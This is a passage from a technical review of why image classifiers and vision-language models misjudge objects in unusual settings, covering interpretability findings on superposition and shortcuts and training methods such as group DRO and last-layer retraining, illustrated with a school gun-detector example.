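A buyer can choose among these methods by running a small experiment on labelled pictures from the place where the classifier will be used, including pictures of harmless objects in odd settings. The buyer runs the classifier about 30 times on each picture, varying the runs by adding randomness to the answers, altering the picture slightly or using separately trained networks. If the answers vary and the correct one is usually the most frequent, voting is worth using, and the buyer can tell from the results how many votes are enough.

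If repeated runs give the same wrong answer, more votes will not help. With a vision-language model, the next thing to try is a larger reasoning budget on the same images, with missed objects and false alarms counted separately, because ORIC shows that one can get worse while the other stays the same. If the mistake persists, the money is better spent on a second camera angle, a closer crop or further training. Certified prediction is worth using only where someone might make small changes to the images and the buyer can accept lower accuracy on unaltered images.

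## Finding the cause inside the network

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, offers several methods for finding which part of the computation makes a classifier keep giving the same wrong answer. These methods make out-of-context failures easier to address if researchers can use them to explain a known failure, predict an unseen one, and edit the network to remove a failure without causing harm elsewhere.

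Explaining a classifier's error is easier than checking the explanation. The vendor and the inspector general explained the Kenwood alert differently, and either explanation could be consistent with the image. An explanation becomes useful when it implies a prediction that a tester can check, for example that the clarinet would not have triggered an alarm if the student had worn a plain shirt.

To predict a failure, a researcher has to study the network, write down a kind of picture that it will misclassify, and only then run the network on such pictures. The prediction should also improve on those that can be made without studying the network's internals. Anyone might guess that a gun detector will have trouble with clarinets and umbrellas, and a classifier's low confidence already flags some errors.

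An edit that fixes one error can also remove useful behavior. The imaginary rifle detector described earlier raised false alarms for four of ten harmless people in camouflage and found 209 of the 220 rifles carried by people in camouflage. Suppose an engineer switches off the parts of the network that respond to camouflage. If the four false alarms disappear but the detector misses another 20 rifles, most schools would prefer the original detector.

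### Confident decisions from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied how little of a picture a network needs to label it confidently. They looked for sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of pixels that keep the network's confidence in its label above a chosen threshold when all the others are masked. The search starts with the whole picture and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least, so the pixels that support the label most strongly remain longest.

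A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so a full search takes about 525,000 runs of the network. A 224-by-224 picture would take over a billion. For ImageNet, the researchers therefore used the gradient to simultaneously estimate the effect of masking each pixel, and they masked many pixels per step.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when only 5 per cent of the pixels remain. The ResNet-18 was trained on whole pictures. Four people classified 100 of the reduced pictures, and the figure for human accuracy on whole pictures comes from someone else's earlier test.

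| Picture | ResNet-18 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 95.2% | about 94% |
| The 5% of pixels that the search kept | 94.8% | 19.2% |
| A random 5% of pixels | 10.1% | not tested |

On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9 per cent of an image's pixels to be 90 per cent confident. For a pizza, those pixels lay mainly on the outline of the plate and the table around it. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also made confident decisions from such small sets of pixels.

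A sufficient subset of pixels does not necessarily reveal a shortcut, because the network may rely on something else when it has the whole picture. Several different subsets can each be enough, and the full search and the gradient version found different ones on CIFAR-10. In one network, the pixels clustered along the bottom border only because of how the search broke ties. A nearly blank picture is also unlike anything in ordinary training data, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to its response to photographs.

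Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the remnants alone. A ResNet-18 trained this way was 95.0 per cent accurate on the remnants of test pictures, and the researchers conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. However, the search kept pixels because they supported the first network's label, so the choice of pixels may itself reveal that label. The new network could then have learned to infer that label, which was right 95 per cent of the time.

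Another of their results suggests that much of what the search finds is specific to one network. A second ResNet-18, trained on whole pictures with a different random seed, correctly classified only 25.8 per cent of the first network's remnants. Two equally accurate networks can therefore depend on different details of the same picture, which may be one reason they fail on different unusual pictures.

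The size of the subset helps somewhat in predicting errors. Misclassified pictures had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones. Their lower confidence should have made their subsets larger, because a network with low confidence can lose fewer pixels. A small subset is therefore a warning sign that adds some information beyond confidence. But the subset can be found only after the picture arrives, and the search takes many runs of the network.

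The World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense* describes how a developer could use the method before deployment. The developer would find the smallest subset of an image's pixels that makes a car's network detect a stop sign. If those pixels showed a tree branch, the developer should expect the car to stop at branches. Photographs of branches would test that prediction, though the article reports no such test. The method doesn't show how to edit the network, because it identifies pixels and not the part of the network that responds to them.

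### Failures designed from the inside

Two older studies made predictions from a network's internal responses. In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Shan Carter and colleagues collected a network's internal responses to many pictures, grouped similar responses and generated an image to illustrate each group. The resulting map shows which patterns the network associates with a label. Near the label "great white shark", the researchers noticed a pattern that resembled a baseball. They guessed that adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale would change the network's answer to "great white shark", and it did.

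In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied individual units in CLIP. Some units responded to a concept whether it appeared as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. If an object's written name activates the same unit as the object, a written label should be able to change the classification. When the researchers stuck a paper sign reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

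The apple example is close to an out-of-context failure because a familiar, clearly visible object appears with something unusual. In both studies, the researchers explained the error with a mechanism they could use to design new errors, which a list of known mistakes would not allow. But a few successes don't show how many failures the same inspection would miss, and people chose which patterns to follow up.

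Neither discovery makes the network easy to fix by editing it. Deleting a unit that responds to the word "iPod" would also weaken the network's response to real iPods. Many units are even worse candidates for deletion because they respond to several unrelated things.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, is one reason for these mixed responses. A layer with two numbers can store two features separately, one in each number, but a third feature has to share those numbers. In an invented example, a layer represents "rifle" by the direction (1, 0), "clarinet" by (0, 1) and "camouflage" by (0.6, −0.8). For each picture, the layer multiplies the direction of each feature present by that feature's strength and adds the results.

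To read a feature back, the network multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's direction and adds the results. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature $j$ as

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. The first term is the correct value, and the sum is interference from the other features. Two directions at right angles don't interfere, but three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another.

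| Features in the picture | Stored numbers | "Rifle" reading | "Clarinet" reading | "Camouflage" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clarinet | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |
| camouflage | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 |
| clarinet and camouflage | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When a picture contains only a clarinet, the network's clarinet and rifle readings are both correct. Adding camouflage to the picture raises the rifle reading by 0.6 and lowers the clarinet reading by 0.8. The rifle reading is then three times the clarinet reading, although there is no rifle. Subtracting 0.6 from every reading and setting negative results to zero would remove the false rifle reading, but it would also remove the clarinet reading.

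Sharing is still worthwhile if the features rarely occur together, because the leaks then seldom matter and the layer can represent more features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress many features into few dimensions and showed that the rarer the features are, the more they share dimensions. The networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples rose with the number of features per dimension, but Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

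The three-feature layer shows why an attacker would benefit. Stevinson and colleagues proved that, in a linear network of this kind, the most efficient way to favour label $k$ over label $j$ is to change each feature in proportion to how well its direction matches $v_k - v_j$. For an attack that turns "clarinet" into "rifle", $v_k - v_j$ is (1, −1). The match is 1 for rifle, −1 for clarinet and 1.4 for camouflage, so the best attack changes camouflage most, even though it is irrelevant. Starting from a plain clarinet, this attack makes the rifle and clarinet readings equal with a total change of size 0.50. An attacker who could alter only the rifle and clarinet features would need 0.71.

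### Whether superposition makes networks vulnerable

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect in both directions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension at a given rarity. In one comparison, the average overlap between feature directions was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

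The amount of superposition did not fully explain how vulnerable the networks were. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks often resisted attacks better than their number of features would suggest. Gorton and Lewis think some arrangements of directions are easier to exploit than others.

In real image classifiers, the researchers could test only how robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They used ResNet-18s that others had trained against attacks of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating features, reconstructed the internal activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because activity that varies in fewer ways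 might also be easier to reconstruct.

Attacked pictures also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But a single-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase under the multi-step attack may partly reflect that the autoencoder was trained on ordinary pictures, which produce different network activity.

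Stevinson and colleagues offer the best evidence that attacks can be predicted from a network's weights. In artificial classification problems, they calculated the most efficient attack from the weights and then ran an ordinary search for attacks. The directions of the calculated and discovered attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the networks had as many dimensions as labels, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When patterns in the training data forced networks to arrange their features in the same way, attacks transferred between them in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent otherwise.

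The researchers then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on photographs and narrowed the layer before the final scores. They used the overlaps between label directions to predict how each successful attack would change the scores of labels other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". With ten labels, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions. It fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, where the predictions accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation.

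So the theory works well where the researchers have forced features to overlap, but it explains little about an ordinary network with enough room for ten labels. Many real classifiers have less room relative to their number of labels. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 labels from 512 numbers. Weight decay, a routine training setting that keeps weights small, can also make a network use fewer dimensions than it has. In one series of networks, strengthening it reduced the dimensions in use from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

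Elimadi (2026) suggests in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, which leaves it less to store. Elimadi repeated Gorton and Lewis's small experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of rarity tested. The design made this result likely, because strong features were 30 times as large as weak ones. By a rough calculation from the published settings, a permitted attack was several times the largest value a weak feature could take, so hardly any information in those features could survive.

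The main evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They count the effective features in a layer from each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as four. If one has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, the four count as about 2.6. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

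Adversarial training sometimes increased superposition in these experiments, though it should always reduce it if superposition were the cause of vulnerability. The number of effective features as much as doubled when networks separated two classes, but fell by up to 60 per cent when they separated ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late layers.

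This doesn't directly contradict Gorton and Lewis, whose real networks had to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes with limited capacity. Bereska and colleagues would expect such a network to lose features. Their result also suggests that extra parameters might help, because a network with spare capacity may be able to resist attacks by adding features instead of giving up useful ones. That is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that fitting data smoothly takes more parameters, although the theorem doesn't involve superposition.

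None of these experiments used natural photographs of objects in strange surroundings, but there is reason to suspect that interference between features also contributes to errors on such photographs. Stevinson and colleagues found that features which often occur together end up in directions that interfere little, because training penalises confusion between them. That penalty is absent for features that hardly ever occur together, so "train" and "office" could overlap because trains are rare in offices. A researcher could test this by listing the pairs of features that overlap most, predicting errors when they appear together, and then photographing or generating those scenes.

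### Sparse autoencoders and a removed shortcut

Before anyone can list overlapping features in an ordinary layer, they have to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a layer's activations $x$, converts them into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of which should be zero, and reconstructs $x$ from that list. Each number in $z$ stands for one candidate feature with its own direction. In the version that Bereska and colleagues use, training minimises

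$$\|x - x'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $x'$ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises the total amount of feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. To learn what a feature represents, a researcher looks at the inputs that activate it most.

The penalty helps when only a few features are active, but it can also make the autoencoder identify the wrong ones. In the three-feature layer, a clarinet with camouflage gives the stored numbers (0.6, 0.2). The autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly either as one unit of clarinet plus one of camouflage, with a penalty of 2, or as 0.6 of rifle plus 0.2 of clarinet, with a penalty of 0.8. Training favors the lower penalty, so the autoencoder would report the same false rifle as the classifier. Such coincidences are rarer in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions,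 but a tool that depends on combinations being common and simple may be least reliable on out-of-context pictures.

Bereska and colleagues note that the number of features depends on the size of the list and the strength of the penalty, and that two training runs can yield different features for the same network. Some features may play no part in what the network computes.

Even so, researchers have used the method to edit a classifier successfully. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) worked with a text classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The researchers found the autoencoder features that most influenced the classifier's output, a person judged which of them related to gender, and the researchers switched those off. The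 edited classifier depended much less on gender and became more accurate on biographies of female professors and male nurses.

The edit needed no biographies that broke the pattern, which helps because developers often have no examples of the rare case. A vendor could try the same with camouflage in a gun detector. But the researchers knew the shortcut was there because they had planted it. It was also irrelevant to the task, so deleting it did little harm, whereas camouflage may be real evidence about whether a long object is a rifle. People may also find it harder to tell what a feature represents in pictures than in short passages of text.

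Later results have lowered expectations for sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to detect something, such as harmful text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that use autoencoder features with probes that use the raw activity under difficult conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. The autoencoder probes had no consistent advantage over good simple baselines.

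In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that autoencoder probes for harmful requests did worse on unfamiliar data than ordinary linear probes on raw activity. The autoencoder probes should have done better if autoencoders separated the true causes of a label from accidental ones. The team gave this line of work a lower priority.

Both findings concern detection, so they don't invalidate the edit by Marks and colleagues, in which a person judged which features were legitimate. They do suggest that shortcuts can't be told from real evidence by the features alone. Someone has to recognise the shortcut, which is hardest when nobody has anticipated the failure.

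### Where the scene enters a vision-language model

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) directly studied how surroundings affect vision-language models. They used an image generator to replace one object in each of 1,862 photographs, for example swapping a laptop in an office for a large piece of ham. The replacements fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. As a control, they also replaced some objects with new ones of the same kind. They then marked where the object was and asked six models to name it.

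When the object was undamaged, the models correctly named about 80 per cent of the original and same-kind objects, about 50 per cent of other objects that fitted the scene well, and about 40 per cent of those that fitted moderately or badly. Poor fit can't explain most of the 40-point drop, because accuracy was already 30 points lower for the other objects that fitted well. The replacements may have been less common objects, and the scoring was strict about names. The remaining 10 points are a better estimate of the effect of fit.

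In a more convincing test, Merlo and colleagues changed only the surroundings, covering the scene with visual noise and leaving the object clear. Accuracy on objects that fit the scene poorly kept rising as the noise increased. For most other objects, it peaked at moderate noise and then fell, as expected if a scene that fits an object helps the network identify it. Noise around an object also makes it stand out, which probably accounts for some of the gain in every group.

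Accuracy fell sharply when the noise was on the object instead, and the models tended to name things that belong in the scene. One of the models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, showed the same general pattern on VISIONS, a set of photographs of real scenes where researchers had physically placed the wrong objects, so the effect is not just a product of the image generator.

Merlo and colleagues then examined that model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the picture contributes when the model produces a word. Attention to the object was higher when the answer was correct, mainly in layers 7 to 15. Objects that fitted the scene badly received more attention than those that fitted well, even when the answer was wrong. Since the model can misname an odd object despite this extra attention, increasing the attention further might not correct the error. The researchers didn't test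 this by altering the attention.

In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) did the reverse by removing the scene. They took 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene and showed them to two models with everything else replaced by grey. Random guessing would identify the kind of scene one time in eight.

| Task | LLaVA 1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-14B |
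|---|---|---|
| Name the scene from the object alone | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| Tell indoors from outdoors from the object alone | 93.8% | 85.0% |
| Identify the object in its full scene | 62% | 91% |
| Identify the object alone | 71% | 76% |

Removing the scene made LLaVA better at identifying the object and InternVL worse. Cropping tightly around an object improved accuracy in several of the earlier studies, but it could therefore reduce accuracy in another model. The photographs were ordinary, so the surroundings should usually have helped, and LLaVA apparently did not use them well.

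To find where the network represents the scene, Vilas and colleagues converted the internal representation of each image patch into scores for words at every layer. The score for the correct scene was higher when the model named the scene correctly. It already predicted correct answers in the first layer, with an AUC of 0.67 for LLaVA and 0.63 for InternVL, and the AUC peaked at about 0.8 in later layers. The score for "indoor" or "outdoor" became informative much later in InternVL, and only in the last few layers in LLaVA.

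These results make a clean edit look difficult. A picture of a stove carries information about kitchens even when no kitchen is visible. That information is present almost from the start of processing, not added by a single late step that an engineer could switch off. The models often classified the scene correctly even when they misclassified the object, which suggests that the two answers come partly from different computations. An edit aimed at one answer might leave the other unchanged.

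The study comes closer to predicting errors. For each object, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal representation was with and without the background. Both models were more likely to answer correctly when this representation was more stable, in all three tasks and after adjusting for the object's size. When InternVL identified objects, a one standard deviation increase in stability was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of a correct answer, equivalent to going from a 76 per cent chance to about 89 per cent.

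Measuring stability requires an outline of the object and a second run of the model, but not the correct label, which a researcher needs to interpret the word scores. Vilas and colleagues found the relationship in pictures whose results they already had. They did not compare stability with the model's confidence or test it on objects in the wrong scene. A vendor could do both by measuring stability on photographs of instruments and tools in school corridors and recording which ones it expects the detector to misclassify before checking the detector's answers.

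## Repairing a classifier that depends on context

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on camouflage can often reduce the problem without building a larger model. If the surroundings shown in each picture are labeled, the developer can change how much each kind of picture counts in training. A developer who only suspects what the shortcut is can edit it out of the pictures. Other methods don't require knowing the shortcut, but they have usually achieved less.

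### Making rare groups count

Suppose the 1,000 pictures in the earlier rifle example are a training set, and training could end in any of three networks. Network A relies on camouflage, while B and C rely more on the object's shape. The last three columns give each network's average loss on each group.

| Group | Pictures | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rifle, ordinary clothes | 730 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
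| rifle, camouflage | 220 | 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| rifle, ordinary clothes | 40 | 6.25 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| no rifle, camouflage | 10 | 25 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| **Plain average** | | | 0.059 | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| **Reweighted average** | | | 0.635 | 0.095 | 0.103 |
| **Worst group** | | | 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Ordinary training favours A because A's high loss on ten pictures of harmless people in camouflage barely raises the unweighted average loss. Reweighting multiplies each picture's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so all four groups have equal influence and B has the lowest weighted loss. Each of those ten pictures now counts as much as 73 pictures from the largest group, so a single wrong label among them can make the classifier much worse.

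Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, considers only the worst group and therefore favours C. It looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\max_g \left(\text{average loss on group } g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer chooses. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each picture, it raises the weight of that picture's group, by more if the loss was high, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight.

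Group DRO fails if the network can memorise its training pictures, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On CelebA's blond-hair task, worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent with either ordinary training or group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large network weights, which prevents memorisation. On Waterbirds the penalty was 10,000 times the usual size, and group DRO reached 84.6 per cent on the worst group. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3 per cent, because a network that can't fit every picture fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones.

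The $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ term makes training concentrate on small groups, where good results on the training pictures are less likely to carry over to new ones. With $C = 2$, it adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5 per cent.

Madras and Zemel tried the same methods on natural photographs. For each label, they formed four groups according to whether the object and its strongest context cue were present. The table shows the average AUC on their hard pictures.

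| Training method | Co-occurrence pictures | Gist pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.865 | 0.826 |
| Reweighting by label only | 0.870 | 0.830 |
| Reweighting by group | 0.905 | 0.849 |
| Group DRO | 0.911 | 0.849 |

Knowing the groups mattered much more than choosing between reweighting and group DRO. The gains were smaller on the gist pictures, probably because a single cue describes the overall scene poorly. Methods that did better on hard pictures tended to do worse on easy ones, and improvements on hard positives tended to come with losses on hard negatives. For example, a classifier with ordinary training recognised the cows better than one trained with group DRO in the photograph of a giraffe with cows on a grassy field, because the grass was a useful cue.

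### Retraining only the last layer

Labelling the surroundings of every training picture is slow. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a method that needs group labels only for a small additional set. The researchers train a network in the ordinary way and then discard its last layer, which combines the features from the earlier layers into a score for each label. They keep every picture in the additional set's smallest group and the same number from each other group. They pass these pictures through the earlier layers and train a new last layer on the resulting features. In this balanced subset, waterbirds appear on land as often as on water, so the background no longer helps identify the bird. The researchers repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

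Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the last layer gives them weights of 2 and 3, a waterbird on land scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the network outputs "landbird". With weights of 4 and 0, the same features give a score of 4, and the network outputs "waterbird".

On Waterbirds, the new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. Such gains are possible only if the earlier layers already compute the features the task needs.

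Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent on normal pictures and 93.7 per cent on grey ones. For a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds, the figure rose from 38.4 to 94 per cent. But both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the bird features may have come from there. The researchers also recovered the needed features from networks without pretraining, except when a very simple shortcut always matched the label and the real object was much harder to recognise.

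The method failed in a newer experiment. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, each agreeing with the label 95 per cent of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with randomised shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of only 19.0 per cent, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3 per cent. The network had apparently never learned to recognise the animals well. The results need independent confirmation because the paper is a single-author preprint and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments.

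Retraining only the last layer also did little to change a preference for texture over shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary ImageNet network chose shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining its last layer on stylised pictures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training the entire network on them raised it to 81.4 per cent. A developer can try retraining the last layer first, then retrain the rest if accuracy on the worst group hardly improves.

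### Editing the training pictures

If developers suspect that a classifier relies on neighbouring objects, they can erase those objects from some of its training pictures. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) did this automatically with COCO photographs, using the dataset's outlines to cut out an object and a second network to fill the hole with plausible background. It erased only objects that covered less than 30 per cent of the picture, because larger holes are hard to fill. The method needs object outlines but no group labels, and developers don't have to know which neighbouring object is the shortcut.

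The same edits can reveal reliance on context. A picture with its keyboard erased should get a lower "keyboard" score than the same picture with something else erased. In one example, the classifier gave 4.67 to the picture without the keyboard but only 1.99 to the picture without the monitors. Shetty and colleagues counted a violation whenever the picture without the object scored higher than any edited picture that still contained it. Their ordinary classifier had violations in 34 per cent of cases on average, and in 95 per cent for computer mice, although it ranked ordinary pictures of mice very well.

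They tried two repairs. The first erased a random object and removed its label. The second did the same and added a penalty for each violation equal to the difference in scores, which would be 2.68 in the keyboard example. The last three columns show mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with an object above those without it (1 is perfect). The unusual scenes come from UnRel, a collection of real photographs of objects in odd relationships.

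| Training | Violations | All COCO pictures | Objects alone | Unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Random objects erased | 32% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Erasing with a penalty | 25% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The penalty reduced violations much more, to about 36 per cent for mice, but simple erasing did better on real photographs of unusual scenes. The penalised network may have partly learned to recognise traces of the editing. A repair that does well on edited pictures therefore needs testing on real ones. The classifier is old, so the size of these gains may not carry over to current models.

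Edits can introduce wrong labels too. In one of Alavi's experiments, swapping backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4 per cent. When 5 per cent of the edits also replaced the bird with one of the other kind but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4 per cent. A vendor who replaces the corridor behind a student might accidentally erase the clarinet, so somebody should inspect a sample of the edited pictures.

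### When nobody knows the shortcut

Developers who can't name the shortcut can look for it in the classifier's mistakes. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network, uses it to find difficult pictures, and gives those pictures more weight when training a second network. JTT still needs group labels on a validation set to choose its settings. Madras and Zemel tested a method that needs no group labels and trains only on the pictures with the highest loss. It raised the AUC by only about 0.01 on both sets of hard pictures.

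Alavi's method instead searches for an explanation. A vision-language model captions pictures that are difficult for the classifier and pictures it classifies correctly with high confidence. A language model turns the differences between the two sets of captions into guesses, such as "the background matters", and an image editor alters that part to test whether the classifier's score changes. The test needs a suitable control, because a large edit can change the score even if the guess is wrong. With its original controls, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one water background for another.

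As with underspecification, no search can succeed without outside knowledge if the shortcut and the object always appear together in the data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that many special methods for data from new sources did not beat well-tuned ordinary training. Alavi's recent comparison covers a narrower problem, in which researchers built the shortcut into the test or already knew about it. All the methods in it used the same type of pretrained network and the same optimiser. The figures are worst-group accuracies. The shortcut in Spawrious is the location.

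| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 34.1% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 26.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 40.2% |
| New last layer | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 44.1% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | not available | not available |
| Edits by an image generator | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 46.5% |

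Group DRO and last-layer retraining beat ordinary training on all four tests, while JTT did worse than ordinary training on Spawrious. Exact edits did best where they were possible, but they only work on pictures that researchers assembled from separate parts. Depending on the dataset, only 14 to 43 per cent of the image generator's edits that passed an automatic check actually switched the background to the other type.

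### Training on unexpected objects

Another option is to train on many kinds of unexpected object without naming any particular shortcut. Li and colleagues did this in the ORIC study, using 600 automatically generated questions about photographs that were not in the test. Half asked about an object that was present and half about one that was absent.

For each question, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote eight answers. Each answer earned one point for being correct and one for following the required format. Training then made answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If two of eight well-formatted answers are correct, the scores are two 2s and six 1s, with an average of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a weight of (2 − 1.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one a weight of about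 −0.6. If all eight are well formatted but wrong, their scores are equal, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The F1 score rose from 79.55 to 82.79, mainly because the model less often reported objects that were absent. On 1,000 questions about absent objects and 1,000 about present ones, it correctly rejected about 51 more absent objects and found about 14 more present ones. The gain in objects found is small enough to be due to chance.

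The training method may explain part of this imbalance. If the model missed certain unexpected objects in all eight answers, it learned nothing from those questions. Li and colleagues don't report how often that happened. In a school, this kind of training might reduce false alarms about clarinets without helping the detector find a gun in an unexpected place.

### Repairs that cause new errors

A classifier may rely on several shortcuts, and removing one can make it depend more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found this on UrbanCars and ImageNet (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023). In Alavi's simple explanation, each cue adds to or subtracts from the score for the correct label. Suppose a gun detector gives clothing a strength of 4, posture 3 and the object's shape 2. The table shows the score for "no rifle" when a harmless person holds a clarinet. A positive score means a correct answer.

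| Person with a clarinet | Before the repair | After removing the clothing cue |
|---|---|---|
| camouflage, ordinary posture | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| ordinary clothes, rifle-like posture | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| camouflage, rifle-like posture | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The worst score improves from −5 to −1, but the detector now raises a false alarm for someone in ordinary clothes. It used to classify this person correctly because the clothing offset the misleading posture.

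Alavi measured this effect on Waterbirds pictures with an added watermark as a second shortcut. Removing the background shortcut raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent, but accuracy fell from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 per cent. A tester can check for substitution by comparing accuracy before and after the repair for every combination of known cues. A drop for any combination is a warning, even if worst-group accuracy has improved.

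A repair can also suppress useful evidence. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that penalties meant to discourage shortcuts sometimes weaken the features that determine the label. Accuracy may then fall even on pictures where the object is clear and the surroundings are neutral. Editing features inside a network, as described earlier, carries a similar risk.

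Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular task, can erode robustness that the model gained in its original training, as Andreassen and colleagues reported in 2021. This is easy to miss because accuracy may still rise. Suppose a model is 80 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures and 78 per cent on unusual ones. The line from the earlier example of effective robustness predicts 68 per cent on the unusual pictures, so the model is 10 points above it. Fine-tuning raises the model's accuracy to 90 per cent on ordinary pictures and 81 per cent on unusual ones, but the line now predicts 81 per cent on the unusual ones. The model is better on both tests but has lost its whole advantage over the line, and it may have become worse on kinds of scene that neither test covers.

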